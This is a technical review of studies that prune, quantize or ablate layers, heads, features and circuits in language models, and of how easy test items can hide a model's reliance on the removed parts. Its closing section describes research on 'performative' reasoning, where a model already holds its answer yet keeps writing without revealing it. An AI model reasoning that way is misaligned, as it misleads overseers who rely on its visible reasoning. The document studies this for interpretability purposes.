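Many studies skip one layer at a time, which can make every layer look dispensable. *No Free Swap* (2026) measured how much skipping layers in GPT-2-Medium raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Skipping layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised it by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. Skipping all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17.0% sum of the separate increases.

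It also matters whether the missing layers are next to each other. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that refines a draft of the text instead of writing it token by token. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K score when the method avoided skipping consecutive layers, but only 40% when it allowed this. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figures were 60% and 8%. Removing layers therefore doesn't always make GSM8K performance collapse, at least in this type of model.

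Healing, or briefly fine-tuning a model after removing layers, changes what the experiment measures. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, this soon reduced Llama-2-70B to near guessing on MMLU, but with healing it worked almost as well as choosing the block by the distance between its input and output representations. Much of the initial damage therefore came from a mismatch between the remaining layers. But fine-tuning can also teach those layers to do some of the missing work, so a healed model may perform well without layers that the intact model relied on.

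### Recall, calculation and scoring

Deleting layers hurts performance on GSM8K more than on MMLU, but the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. GSM8K requires calculation, while much of MMLU tests recall. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution, while on MMLU it only has to choose one of four options. Either difference could explain the larger drop on GSM8K.

To test whether producing long outputs was the problem, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned Llama-2-70B write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first as layers were removed, so they concluded that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and not for producing long outputs. The test was not very sensitive, because the intact model scored only about 43% this way, 18 points above guessing, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

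HellaSwag does not fit their conclusion easily either. The model picks the most plausible of four endings to an everyday passage, which requires neither calculation nor a written solution.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that the measured effect of removing a layer depends on how answers are scored. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores sharply. Because the questions were identical, their subject and difficulty cannot explain the change.

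Song and colleagues describe no healing step, which may be why their result differs from that of Gromov and colleagues. An unhealed model might still favour the right option but fail to write it in a form that the scoring software recognises. The same problem affects Song and colleagues' finding that GSM8K accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases, with sharp drops at layers 6, 23 and 35. Layer 35 is the model's last, and Gromov and colleagues found that the last layer changes the vector so much that it should always be kept. Removing it may damage any output, whether or not the question needs reasoning.

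Scoring whole solutions can also make moderate damage look like total failure. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) pruned 25% of a small maze-solving model. The pruned model still got 86.4% of individual cells right, down from 99.5%, but the share of mazes it solved completely fell from 86.8% to zero. Long calculations are similar, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

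Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked models for one-digit answers to arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, so the models did not need to write at length. Deleting a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%. Further training on answers from the intact models raised it only to 51.1%. Poor writing therefore cannot fully explain the loss. In one longer solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that 32 chickens lay 6 eggs each per day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

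The table combines these results. Because the models and methods differ, only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| | Choosing an option or giving one token | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly recall or language** | MMLU survives the loss of many layers (Gromov and colleagues) | MMLU suffers from the loss of some middle and deep layers (Song and colleagues); summaries mostly survive the loss of one layer (Shrestha and colleagues) |
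| **Calculation** | One-digit sums fall from 72.5% to 29% (Shrestha and colleagues) | GSM8K falls from the first deletion (Gromov and colleagues) |

Both calculation and written answers seem to make a model more sensitive to missing layers. The one-digit sums do not fully separate calculation from difficulty, though. The intact models got more than a quarter of these seemingly trivial sums wrong when answering immediately, so many were close to the limit of what those models could do in one pass.

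Other comparisons of task types are less controlled. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studied Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components, which also carry information along a text. Removing all attention from the middle third of the layers reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. Removing the state-space components from the last third lowered MMLU accuracy only from 56.8% to 53.8%, but removing them from the first third lowered it to 25.5%. Ablation can therefore also hurt performance on knowledge questions when it removes something they need.

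### Percentages that hide the floor

Layer-pruning studies often report retention, the share of the original score that remains. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retrained the model. They report retention of almost 90% on multiple-choice tests but 63.4% on tasks with written answers.

Guessing inflates the first figure. On a test with two options, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% retains 90% of its score. But its margin above guessing falls from 30 points to 22, so it retains only 73% of that margin. Two of the seven multiple-choice tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, have two options. The gap between multiple-choice and written tasks is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the published figures.

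It is unlikely to disappear, because some of the losses on written tasks are very large. Pruning reduced Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K training problems, but accuracy recovered only to 51.5%. They also tested Minitron, a public version of the model with half its layers removed. Its developers had trained it on about 94 billion tokens after pruning, but it still scored only about half as high as the original on GSM8K.

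### Pruning weights in image classifiers

Weight pruning removes individual weights throughout the network. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Researchers then test the model, either immediately or after further training. Sparsity is the share of weights removed.

An early study of what pruning costs individual items involved image classifiers, not language models. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity and recorded the label that most of the 30 gave each image. They then counted the images for which this majority label differed from that of 30 unpruned networks. These are their results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories:

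| Change to the network | Accuracy | Images with a new majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 (3.6%) |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 (4.4%) |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 (6.1%) |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 (10.3%) |
| None removed, numbers stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 (4.0%) |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points but changed the majority label for 10.3% of the images. Some of these changes may have little to do with pruning. Storing the numbers in 16 bits hardly affected accuracy but changed the majority label for 4% of the images, probably because the networks were almost evenly split on them. If that many labels would have changed anyway, pruning accounts for the change in about 6% of the images, which is still more than the fall in accuracy.

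The affected images were hard for the unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a study with 85 participants, people found the given label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. A set of hard inputs can therefore include many with faulty labels, and a change in results on those inputs is weak evidence about what the model can do.

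Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason for such a pattern. They show that the rise in loss for a group of items is at most

‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ *λ* × ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

Here Δ is the change in the weights, which is the same for every group. The gradient *g* measures how steeply the group's loss changes with the weights, and *λ* measures how sharply the loss curves. Both tend to be larger for groups the model classifies poorly. The limit on *λ* contains the term *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability for one of two classes. This term is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%.

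In their tests on photographs of faces, the groups with the lowest accuracy before pruning did tend to lose the most. The formula gives only an upper limit, but it shows that hard items can lose more even if the removed weights had no special role in solving them. The same problem of fragility arises with written reasoning.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They pruned language models and varied task difficulty in six ways, including the number of options in a question, the length of the text containing the answer and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights without doing worse on MMLU when the prompt had five examples, but not when they made the questions harder by removing the examples.

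In all six settings, pruning caused larger losses on the harder versions. But Yin and colleagues measured each loss relative to the starting score, which exaggerates the effect of difficulty. Vicuna-13B scored 78.35% on PIQA, their easiest task in one comparison, and 36.40% on OpenBookQA, their hardest. A 5-point loss would count as 6.4% on PIQA and 13.7% on OpenBookQA. Changing the number of answer options creates a similar problem. A model reduced to guessing still scores 50% with two options but only 25% with four, so its score has less room to fall on the easy version.

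Varying the number of examples or the text length leaves the number of options unchanged, so it is better evidence that difficulty matters. It still doesn't show that the small weights store anything specific to hard tasks, because the mechanism Tran and colleagues describe could produce the same result.

Yin and colleagues report that quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, did not follow the pattern. As they pruned more weights, the loss grew steadily in every setting, with rank correlations of at least 0.975, while the correlations for quantization ranged from 0.316 to 0.872. The quantization correlations were still higher in the harder settings of both tasks tested, which suggests that quantization harmed the harder versions more consistently.

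Later studies of mathematics support that interpretation. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) stored a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in 4 bits and tested it on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) tested a pruned reasoning model on a similar range. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

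| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized model | 0.00 | 1.40 | 4.17 |
| Pruned model | 1.9 | 3.1 | 14.0 |

All three benchmarks require calculation and a written solution, so the factors behind both rival explanations are roughly constant in this comparison. It is the best evidence here that difficulty itself matters. The quantized model's loss on AIME amounts to only five of 120 questions, but *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* also found larger losses on the harder levels of MATH-500. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found the same order across GSM8K, MATH and AIME, with the largest losses in small models.

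Part of the effect may come from length, since harder problems take more steps and small errors add up. If compression lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy falls by 4 points on one-step problems, but from about 90% to 60% on ten-step problems.

The pruned model also wrote more. On GSM8K, its average thinking length doubled from 386 to 799 tokens, so it lost little accuracy but needed to do considerably more work. On AIME, the share of answers that reached the length limit rose by 13.1 points, almost as much as accuracy fell. Many of the lost answers may have been unfinished rather than wrong, and a longer limit might have saved some.

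### Do harder problems use more layers?

If hard problems depend on deeper computation, one would expect the later layers to be more active when a model solves them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer while the model processed the first part of a text, then measured how much this changed what later layers added to the residual stream at the tokens that followed. A layer whose absence changes a lot gets a large effect, *e*. They summarised the results in a depth score:

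depth score = (1 × *e*₁ + 2 × *e*₂ + 3 × *e*₃ + …) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + …)

Csordás and colleagues calculated the average position of the layers, weighted by their effects, which rises when later layers matter more. They did this for problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and for questions that required combining different numbers of facts, with 20 examples of each. The average did not rise with difficulty in either case.

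The researchers also tested the model on simple sums, replacing one token's vector at a time with an uninformative average. All the numbers in the sum mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model worked through the operations in order, the numbers for later operations should have stayed important in later layers. They conclude that the model processes every problem with much the same fixed circuit.

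Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to the Qwen-2.5 models and to versions trained for long reasoning. They define a model's effective depth as the point where it stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. One of their measures compares the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. A negative similarity suggests that the layer is erasing information, and a positive one that it is strengthening existing information. By this measure, effective depth is the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive.

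| Model | Total layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

In these three models, the change came slightly later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no later on the much harder AIME problems. Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vector at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They looked for the layer where this early prediction comes close to the final one, and again found that it was not consistently deeper for harder problems. They acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, and one is clearly unreliable in places. For the smallest long-reasoning model, it gave an effective depth of layer 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME.

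Both studies average over many tokens of an answer, which may hide any extra depth. A written solution breaks a hard problem into small steps, so most of its tokens may be no harder to predict than those in the solution to an easy problem. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought makes up for the lack of deeper computation inside the network. Their results are therefore good evidence that models don't use more layers per token when they can write out the steps, but weaker evidence about questions they must answer in a single pass.

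### Evidence that depth use can adapt

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested single-pass answers. The models read short family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and had to name the one-word relationship between two of the people. The stories took two to ten steps of inference, but the format and the type of answer stayed the same.

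Using the logit lens, the researchers found some adaptation to difficulty in several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of difficulty.

They also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original activations at one token and layer to see which restorations brought back the original answer. This shows where in the network information about the relationship moves between tokens. Pretrained models generally began moving it earlier in longer stories, and so used more layers to combine it.

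The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they retrained all the weights, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention weights, using a method that preserves more of the original model, answers emerged at similar depths for easy and hard stories. The models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

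This suggests that transformers can learn to use more depth on harder inputs, but that ordinary pretraining only weakly encourages this. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

Models can also use different layers for different parts of one task. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a trained version of the logit lens to follow models answering multiple-choice questions. The models narrowed the possible outputs to the valid options in early layers and chose between those options in deeper ones.

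Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for the best sequence of layers for each question, letting the search skip or repeat layers. For more than 75% of the questions that a model already got right, they found a shorter sequence that also gave the right answer. On harder mathematics problems, the successful sequences used early, middle and late layers more evenly.

Finding a shorter sequence of layers that outputs the right answer is only weak evidence that the intact model doesn't rely on the missing layers, because the search used the right answer to decide which sequences to keep. It tried up to 200 sequences per question, and on multiple-choice questions some will be right by luck. The search raised one small Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 20.8%, which is below chance, to 98.2%.

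### Two different questions

The claim that models use no extra layers on hard problems is compatible with the finding that removing layers hurts performance more on those problems, because the depth score measures where in the network the effects lie, not how large they are. If skipping any layer had twice the effect on a hard problem as on an easy one, every *e* in the formula would double and the score would stay the same. Effective depth likewise marks where a change happens, not how much accuracy depends on the layers before or after it.

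The two findings are compatible even if each layer does the same amount of work on every item, because answers to hard items have smaller margins and so become wrong more easily. Csordás and colleagues also found that the later layers, which have little effect on future tokens, are as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Deleting the later layers could therefore introduce small errors throughout a long solution, even if those layers never perform an extra reasoning step.

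For pretrained models, the studies of depth use are evidence against one explanation of the losses, which is that the deep layers carry out additional steps that only hard problems need. This evidence isn't decisive, because Curth and colleagues found some adaptation in a more controlled task.

A researcher could also test this directly with their family stories by deleting each layer in turn and comparing how far the margin falls on two-step and ten-step stories. If deep layers perform extra steps for long stories, deleting them should lower the margin more on those stories. If the margin falls equally on both, the layers probably do the same work regardless of story length.

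## Removing attention heads, features and circuits

Skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, so many studies remove smaller parts. GPT-2-small, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head produces a vector *h*, the network multiplies it by a matrix *W*, and the attention block adds up the results:

attention output = *W*₁*h*₁ + *W*₂*h*₂ + … + *W*₁₂*h*₁₂

To zero-ablate head 3, a researcher sets *h*₃ to zero before the multiplication. Zeroing a slice of the attention output instead is a mistake, because it deletes a little of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this mistake in existing code. On a copying task, the effects it produced had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

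A feature is a pattern in the activations, not a physical part of the network. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activation = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + error

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *z* is that feature's strength on the current input and is usually zero. Removing a feature means setting its *z* to zero and leaving the other terms unchanged.

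A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether what remains behaves like the full model.

### Confidence losses that accuracy misses

Huang tested GPT-2-small on two tasks. In the copying task, the prompt was four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to output the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. It got 99.5% of the copying items right and none of the sums.

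Accuracy could not fall any further on the sums, and on the copying items it could stay the same while the model's confidence fell. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. On the copying task, the model almost always ranked the right word first, but the word's log-probability averaged only −0.83 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%.

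Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn on half of the copying items, picked the five whose removal did the most damage, and measured their effects on the other half. Removing these five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. Huang did not remove the five heads together.

For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the five selected heads.

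| | Copying | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −0.83 | −7.44 |
| Average loss from removing a selected head | 0.412 | about 0.27 |
| Average loss from removing a random head | 0.029 | about 0.02 |

The losses on arithmetic can be calculated from the differences between tasks that Huang reports. They fit poorly with the idea that the five heads' purpose is copying. GPT-2-small could not do these sums, so the loss of 0.27 nats cannot come from removing a working method of addition. The heads more likely do something general that many tasks need. Four of the five are in the first two layers.

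The selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets showed a gap at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 items per task instead of 200, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and 27.4% of random sets matched it. The experiment therefore did not establish that these heads are specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the gap was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it, so the result may depend on the model.

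A drop in log-probability on items the model always fails is weak evidence of reliance, because general damage can also cause it. A task the model can do would be a better comparison. Huang's tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty, so the experiment shows how the choice of score can hide an effect, but it does not test whether reliance rises with difficulty.

### Simple and complex database queries

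In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) varied complexity within one kind of task. They trained small models to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. At the simplest level, the model only has to pick columns from a table, as in "SELECT salary FROM employees". The second level adds sorting, and the third adds operations such as counts and averages.

Harrasse and colleagues took the smallest model, which has two layers, and replaced the output of its feed-forward blocks with an average over 200 examples. The first layer's block was important at every level of query difficulty. At the third level, the second layer's block became important too, and the average was no longer an adequate substitute for the real output. A researcher who tested only the simplest queries could have concluded that the second layer's block was dispensable.

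The intact models wrote 98.8% of the simplest queries and 94.3% of the third-level queries exactly right, so neither a floor effect nor a large difference in starting accuracy explains the change. Training might explain it, because Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each level, and the copies may have learned to use their layers differently.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by testing a single copy, trained on the third level, on all three levels. They kept only the heads that a search had linked to the task and ablated the rest.

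| Level | Heads kept, out of 32 | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1: choosing columns | 19 | 97.6% |
| 2: adding sorting | 16 | 74.6% |
| 3: adding counts and averages | 18 | 78.3% |

Ablating about half of the heads did little harm on the simplest queries and much more on the others. However, the harm did not rise steadily across the three query levels, and the search used a looser rule for choosing heads on the third level than on the other two.

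Query length may account for part of the difference, since small errors add up over more tokens. The queries average 13 tokens on the first level and 42 on the third, so an ablated model that got each token right 99% of the time would write 88% of the short queries and 66% of the long ones perfectly. *TinySQL* is therefore good evidence that simple inputs can make a part look unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the part has a special role on complex ones.

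### Feature ablations

Removing a few features can have a very large effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that require the model to follow a pattern in the prompt. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, then removed them all at once at the last token before the answer. They repeated this with several types of sparse autoencoder, two of which are reported here.

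| Task | Features removed (ReLU SAE) | Accuracy left | Features removed (TopK SAE) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 95.7% | 5 | 65.1% |
| Giving the label for a set of trigger words | 25 | 76.5% | 9 | 18.4% |
| Applying a rule about made-up words | 78 | 71.3% | 22 | 47.1% |
| Translating a word | 27 | 89.9% | 14 | 72.9% |

Hoang and colleagues kept only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100% in every row. Each drop in accuracy is therefore the share of those examples on which the model needed the removed features, or at least needed them undisturbed. Removing equally large random sets of features with similar activity left average accuracy between 93.4% and 98.7%, so most of the larger drops are specific to the chosen features.

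The copying row shows how much the result depends on the SAE. With the same model and task, five features from one SAE accounted for 4.3 points of accuracy and five from the other accounted for 34.9. A small effect may mean that the SAE spread the relevant information over features the researcher did not remove.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on benchmarks it mostly failed. Unmodified, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They strengthened three supposed reasoning features, one at a time, instead of removing them. Accuracy was then 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% on AIME, and 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6% on GPQA.

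These drops in score are weak evidence that the model relies on the features. Adding too much of a feature can disrupt a model that doesn't rely on it, and two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the intervention damaged the answers more generally. The features also may not represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues could activate 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the configuration, by inserting a few associated words, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning.

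Neither study breaks its results down by difficulty. Tiwari and colleagues, who removed features that a truth probe reads, reported separate results for twelve categories of statement, but those categories are not levels of difficulty. The claim that easy items hide reliance has therefore been tested less directly for features than for written reasoning. Hoang and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test because a program generates most of them, so a researcher could, for example, lengthen the sequence to be copied and repeat the same ablation at each length.

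### Removing several parts together

A model can still answer an easy item correctly after an ablation if another route replaces the missing part. For example, if two heads can each supply most of what an answer needs, removing only one may not change the answer. This is common enough among heads to undermine any study that removes them one at a time.

| Heads removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
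| A | 2.8 |
| B | 2.8 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Each head appears to be worth 0.2, but removing both costs 2.5. The difference is the interaction between them:

interaction = margin without both − margin without A − margin without B + intact margin

Here the interaction term is 0.5 − 2.8 − 2.8 + 3.0 = −2.1. It would be zero if the two contributions added up. More data from removing A alone and B alone can't reveal it, because the calculation also uses the last row of the table, where both are removed.

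Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much changing one component at a time can miss in an idealised case. Suppose the model's output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the outputs of *k* components, each of which affects the next linearly. Such a polynomial has (*k* + 3)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 1)/6 coefficients, and changing one component at a time determines at most 1 + 3*k* independent combinations of them. That is 7 out of 10 for two components and 16 out of 56 for five, which leaves at least 30.0% and 71.4% undetermined, respectively.

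Changing one component at a time also misses things in real networks, which are less tidy. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tried to rediscover a known circuit in GPT-2-small by restoring one head at a time in a corrupted run. The circuit completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When effects were measured by the difference in logits, this method found only one of the circuit's three Name Movers, the heads that write the right name. In GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring feed-forward blocks together located factual recall more sharply than adding up the effects of restoring each block alone.

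The replacement route may already be active before the ablation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. Removing one pathway would leave the others still writing the answer.

Removing heads together does not always reveal more than removing them separately. Kadu and colleagues measured the interaction between pairs of heads in the circuit with the Name Movers. In each pair, an S-Inhibition head, which makes the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name, feeds into a Name Mover. When they changed both heads' outputs, the two effects on the model's output nearly added up. The interaction was typically only 2.62% of the Name Mover's own effect, although the largest single value in a typical run reached 17.4%. A replication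 on 24 new prompts also found small interactions.

That result is compatible with the strong interaction Gong and colleagues found between Name Movers and their backups on the same task, because backups do the same job as the heads they replace, while an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover do different jobs. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the Name Mover's output by hand, so their measurement leaves out the S-Inhibition head's effect on the Name Mover. Joint ablation is most likely to reveal something when several parts can supply the same information.

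It is hard to know which parts to remove together. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2-small's 144 heads, but not all of the roughly 481 million sets of five. None of these experiments compares easy and hard items, so it remains open whether backups hide more of the model's reliance on the removed parts when items are easy than when they are hard.

### Circuits that fail on particular inputs

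A circuit test removes many parts together, so it avoids some of these problems, but researchers have mostly judged circuits by their average match with the full model. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst matches instead. They tested three published circuits:

- the circuit with the Name Movers, which names the person receiving a gift;
- one that completes a range of years with a later year;
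- one that names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

For each task, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. The divergence is zero when both give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

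| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Recipient of a gift | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The gift circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. Seven of the Python circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement input, which had a parameter named "file". The year circuit was much more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer matched the model's.

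The means in the table are also high. If a model were certain of an answer and the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%, the divergence would be about 5.15. This test is stricter than the ones the circuits originally passed, because the replacement sentence could differ in its object and place as well as its names. That may partly explain the large means, but the gap between the mean and the worst cases is still informative.

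A sentence about a necklace is not obviously harder than one about a drink, so sorting the items by difficulty would probably not have exposed this failure. A researcher also needs to look at the worst individual items, which does not require a huge sample. The sixth-largest of 1,049 independent measurements is at or above the true 99th percentile about 95% of the time, according to a formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove.

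Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs in a more controlled way. They used a copying task like Huang's, with longer sequences, and drew the words from groups that were more or less common in the training data of five Pythia models. For each group, an automated search deleted connections from the model one by one. It deleted a connection if doing so kept the divergence from the full model below a threshold τ:

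KL(full model ‖ circuit without the connection) < τ

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words got 92.1% of the items with more common words right, while circuits found with more common words got only 71.7% of the items with rarer words right. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every group, so this gap was hard to predict from its accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections that the search had kept for only one group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped that group.

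Circuit size is a simpler explanation. In Pythia-1.4b, the search kept 3.2% of the connections for one of the rarer groups but 2.5% for the most common. With common words, it probably discarded connections that make little difference for those words but matter for rare ones. Easy items hide reliance in a similar way, but here it happens while the researcher is still choosing what belongs in the circuit. The pattern may not be general, because on a task that involved choosing between "is" and "are", circuits found with common words transferred better in four of the five models.

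Two other results make it risky to assume that a model does not use a part just because a circuit leaves it out. Separate searches on the same group of words in Pythia-1.4b found circuits that shared, on average, only 38.5% of their combined connections. Many studies also test a circuit loosely, by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in it. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections the search had selected.

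### Heads that respond to difficulty

Some heads are active in different ways on easy and hard problems, which may look like evidence that the model relies on them more when a problem is hard. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict the difficulty label of a mathematics problem from the model's activations at the end of the question. They then scored each head in the last layer by how far its output alone moved the probe's estimate:

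difference = average score on hard problems − average score on easy problems

Researchers identified four attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct associated with hard problems and four associated with easy ones. When they doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth, the probe's difficulty estimate for level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite change lowered it to 1.6.

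This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scaling the heads up or down was almost bound to change the probe's estimate. The heads add their output directly to the vector that the probe reads, and Lee and colleagues chose them because their output moved the probe. In a stricter check with a separate probe and new problems, the change meant to lower Qwen's estimate lowered it by 0.135, but the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The change meant to raise the estimate lowered it slightly. In a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, changing the chosen heads lowered the estimate by 0.653, compared with 0.073 for random heads.

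Changing the heads also made some models write more and others write less. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were still right, so their experiments do not test the models' reliance on intermediate computation.

A head could track difficulty perfectly and still have no influence on the answer. As with layers, a head that behaves identically on every problem could also matter only on hard ones, because the margins there are smaller. Finding out how much the heads matter at each level of difficulty requires removing them at that level.

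## Reading the answer early with probes

A model may hold its final answer in its activations partway through its reasoning. If a probe can read that answer, the rest of the text may seem unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

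### Predicting the answer from an unfinished chain

The researchers gave the models four-option questions, cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut. They used a probe, forced answers and a second model that read only the text.

The probe uses the activations of one layer. It gives each token so far a weight, averages the activations using those weights and converts the average into a probability for each option:

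probabilities = softmax(*W* × (*a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*h*ₜ))

Each *h* is one token's activation vector, the weights *a* sum to 1, and softmax turns the four resulting scores into probabilities. Training determines *W* and the rule that produces the weights. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from chains cut at random points. Simpler probes that used only one token did little better than guessing.

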